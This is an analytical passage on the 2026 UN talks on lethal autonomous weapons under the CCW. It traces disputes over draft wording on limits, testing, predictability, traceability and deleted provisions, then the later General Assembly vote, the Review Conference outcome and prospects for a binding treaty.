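The December draft was less strict about limits. It said that states "should" keep a weapon's effects under control, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, but it set no maximum for any of these. An army could therefore have counted either 24 hours or one hour as a limit, though in the earlier example of the drone that mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles, a one-hour flight was far safer.

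Under the draft, states would also keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". The July version dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, so the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Another provision called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after 20 minutes would comply even if nobody could deactivate it before then.

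The provision on learning dealt with systems that change after launch. "Mission parameters" presumably include the target type and the area. Suppose a drone has orders to attack armoured vehicles and adjusts its recogniser in flight until it also accepts tractors. Its orders still specify armoured vehicles, so a lenient reader could say that no parameter has changed. The rule would clearly cover this case only if it mentioned changes in how the system recognises its targets.

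The word "significantly" leaves another gap, because small changes can add up. If each update changes a drone's answer for 0.2% of objects, no single update looks significant. But after 100 updates that each affect a random 0.2%, the drone would have changed its answer at least once for about 18% of objects (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). A rule against gradual change needs to compare the current system with the approved version, rather than with the version before the latest update.

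Other parts of the text used "significant" or "substantial" to describe changes that call for a new legal review. The United Kingdom preferred "material", saying it was more familiar to the lawyers who do this work, and the chair adopted that word throughout the draft of 3 September. The choice could matter in practice, because an update that changes only one answer in 1,000 is statistically small but surely material if the changed answers are all about ambulances.

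States also disagreed about testing. By 2 September the draft mentioned simulations without calling them realistic, and Australia, Mexico and Ukraine argued for realistic ones. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other tests might show how a weapon performs. Utrecht University, an observer, objected that the draft no longer required testing in "variable" environments. It warned that a state could comply by testing in a few environments unlike those where it would use the weapon. The Air Force's target recogniser had this problem with a new sensor angle. Several delegations took up the ICRC's idea of requiring "representative" environments. That would address the problem more directly than requiring realism, because a simulation can look very realistic and still omit conditions the weapon would face in use, such as snow.

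### The argument over four adjectives

Paragraph 40(c), which dealt with whether a weapon was predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, had the longest list of disputed words. Delegations argued over almost all of them, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September.

Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the terms. Singapore supported "adequately" or "sufficiently", noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the paragraph set. Japan agreed, and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently predictable". Mexico welcomed the fuller list without asking for a qualifier. Peru wanted to keep predictability and reliability and also mention the other two. Spain called "predictable, explainable and traceable" cornerstones of compliance with the law. Panama wanted the paragraph left unchanged and said a very large number of states did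 too.

The requirement is hard to take literally without a qualifier, because no weapon is completely predictable. Even a good guided bomb sometimes misses. States would have to read "sufficiently" into the text or accept that all their weapons violated it. But if "sufficiently" is left undefined, each government can decide what is sufficient, and the ICRC's proposal has the same weakness.

Australia's explanation of its proposal was better than the single word. Australia said that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's effects within the law, which at least gives a commander something to check. If the forecast for an attack is between zero and two civilian deaths, the commander can weigh that against the military advantage. If it is between zero and 40, the commander probably can't, and the system is not predictable enough for that attack,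 whatever its average error rate.

Predictability and reliability are also different requirements. If one in ten shells in a batch fails to explode, the batch is unreliable, but a gunner who knows the failure rate can plan for it. A text that required only reliability would permit a landmine that always works, even though nobody can foresee who its victims will be. Ukraine, which has more recent experience with such weapons than almost any other state, wanted to keep both words. It said any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable system, and called the paragraph "ordinary common sense".

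The United Kingdom would have required explanations for the people who decide on a system's development and use, but not for outside investigators or the families of people killed. This requirement is more achievable than asking developers to explain every output of a neural network to everyone.

The British delegation also questioned "traceable". It pointed out that engineers use the word to mean that a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, not that a weapon can be traced back to a responsible commander. The delegation considered the engineers' meaning so close to explainability that the text could refer to "explainability" instead.

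The two overlap less than that suggests. Suppose a drone contains an opaque network, but the army keeps the training data, the software version, the pictures from the flight and the score for each object. Investigators could trace what happened without being able to explain why the network took a tractor for a tank. If a drone instead followed simple written rules but kept no records, they could explain the rules without being able to establish what the drone had seen. Removing "traceable" from the text would drop the requirement that armies can most easily meet with today's learned systems.

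Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested avoiding the dispute by writing the substance of each word into the paragraphs where it mattered. It reasoned that the rules on proportionality and precautions presuppose predictability, though the law doesn't name it as a separate requirement. For traceability, it proposed that states keep records "such as operational logs" so that they could review how a weapon had functioned.

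This seems better than any of the adjectives, because an inspector can check whether a log exists. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys any log on board, and jamming may stop it from sending one. The army could still record the software version, the target type and the limits set before launch. Such a record might have settled whether the Kargu-2s in Libya were flying autonomously.

### What disappeared in the last two days

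On 3 September the chair deleted the paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations, which he did not name, refused "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of any mention of transfers.

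The paragraph had practical problems too. Australia wanted exceptions for countermeasures, since an army may need a few prohibited weapons to learn how to defeat them. Ukraine asked whether the ban was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. But without the paragraph, the text mainly restricts use. A state could build a large stock of weapons it could not lawfully use, then decide under the pressure of war whether to use them.

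The same draft softened the requirement to understand a weapon. In den Bosch explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now asked states to ensure that a weapon "can be understood". An army with an accurate manual that no operator has read would satisfy the new wording but not the old. In den Bosch kept the disputed terms and tried to clarify them because many delegations considered them important.

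*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the United Nations text in the final 15 hours. They reportedly deleted phrases requiring AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The report relies on anonymous sources, but Austria gave a consistent account at a meeting the following week, without naming anyone. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria said that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone.

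Dropping the words from paragraph 40(c) matters less if Utrecht University was right that a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already requires predictability. But that ban mainly concerns individual attacks, whereas paragraph 40(c) concerned development and testing, when engineers can still redesign a weapon. Without the words, more of the burden falls on the commander, who usually knows much less about the software than its developers do.

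The American position is a little odd, since Directive 3000.09 already requires tests that give sufficient confidence in how a weapon will work. The United States may have objected less to the idea than to accepting it as an international standard.

Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, was more open about such worries. Just before the adoption, it stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control over a weapon. It added that "must" in the text refers only to each state's existing obligations. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

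Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That seems fair. The final report gives states a shared definition and a common starting point, but it requires less on unpredictability than many of them were ready to accept.

### The October vote and the November conference

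In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. A similar resolution, which won 156 votes in 2025, urged the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The committee decides by majority, so no single government can block such a resolution, but the resolution is not binding.

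The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol that would be added to the CCW. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the disagreements left over from the GGE.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough. In September it had said that a renewed GGE should remain a forum for discussions. China had taken a middle position, supporting the development of rules within the CCW and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

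*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 98 states in favour of a treaty. JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting or being open to negotiating one, so some may want to see the text before committing themselves. The list has 65 fewer states than voted for the October resolution.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late. It instructed the GGE to meet in 2027 and 2028 and "elaborate" an instrument. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and governments will decide only when the drafting is finished. "Elaborate" goes further than the 2023 mandate, which was only to consider and formulate elements, but the seven states wanted the stronger word "negotiate".

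The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement in 2026. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST names both Russia and the United States.

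### Whether consensus can produce binding rules

The CCW's members have agreed on new weapons rules before. In 1995 they adopted by consensus a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and in 1996 they tightened their rules on mines. A protocol binds only the states that separately accept it, so Russia could allow one to be adopted and then decline to join it.

Russia and the United States nevertheless have a reason to resist, because a protocol that most states joined would put pressure on the others and might influence how courts and lawyers read the law that already binds everyone. Turkey guarded against the second effect in September by insisting that its agreement did not acknowledge any settled rules of customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

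Consensus also favours governments that want no rules, because they lose very little by refusing a weak text, whereas governments that want rules lose a lot. On 3 September Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable". The text apparently lost more wording after that, but neither country blocked it.

A hypothetical example shows why supporters keep diluting their text. Suppose 125 of the 128 members would accept any reasonable text, and the other three decide independently, each with a 50% chance of accepting a strict rule and a 90% chance of accepting a weak one. The chance of winning over all three is then 12.5% (0.5³) for the strict rule and 73% (0.9³) for the weak one. If the strict rule would prevent 100 deaths a year and the weak one 30, the weak rule prevents more deaths in expectation, about 22 a year against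 12.5, so diluting the text can be reasonable. But the comparison changes if the weak rule replaces a strict one that supporters could have adopted elsewhere.

A binding protocol by 2028 therefore seems possible but not likely. It would probably restate existing law on unforeseeable effects and add some duties on testing and training. The ban on blinding lasers is only a partly encouraging precedent, because armies had little use for those weapons and had not yet deployed them. Several CCW members are now building autonomous weapons, and according to some reports, both Ukraine and Russia have already killed people with them.

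### A treaty made elsewhere

States that want stricter rules could pursue them outside the CCW. Canada and other states did this with the 1997 mine ban, and Norway led a similar process that produced the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty is perhaps a closer parallel. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption by consensus, and within a week its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote.

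The GGE's report would make such a move easier, because it gives supporters a definition and a list of rules that every CCW member has already accepted as a basis for discussion. Supporters could also restore what was cut in the last two days, including the ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Russia has called discussing the subject in other forums "counterproductive", and the United Kingdom considers the CCW uniquely suited to it.

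The main drawback of a strict treaty on autonomous weapons is that the United States, Russia and China would probably not join it, just as they have not joined the treaties on mines or cluster munitions. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Even without the major powers, a treaty would stop its members from using the weapons, might discourage companies and banks in those countries from supporting their production, and could make their use embarrassing for everyone else. But the use would be embarrassing only if somebody noticed it, and although anyone who finds a mine can identify it, a drone choosing its own target looks the same as one with a pilot. A separate treaty would therefore need the record-keeping that Utrecht University proposed even more than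 a CCW protocol would, but it could oblige only its own members to keep the records.

Supporters don't have to choose before 2028. They can work on the CCW text for two years and go to the General Assembly if the result is too weak. The possibility of a General Assembly treaty might help the talks in Geneva if the United States and Russia would rather shape a modest protocol than watch others write a strict treaty. That depends on whether they believe militarily important countries would join the treaty. France and the United Kingdom accepted the GGE's report, but the British delegation has put preserving consensus within the CCW among its main aims.
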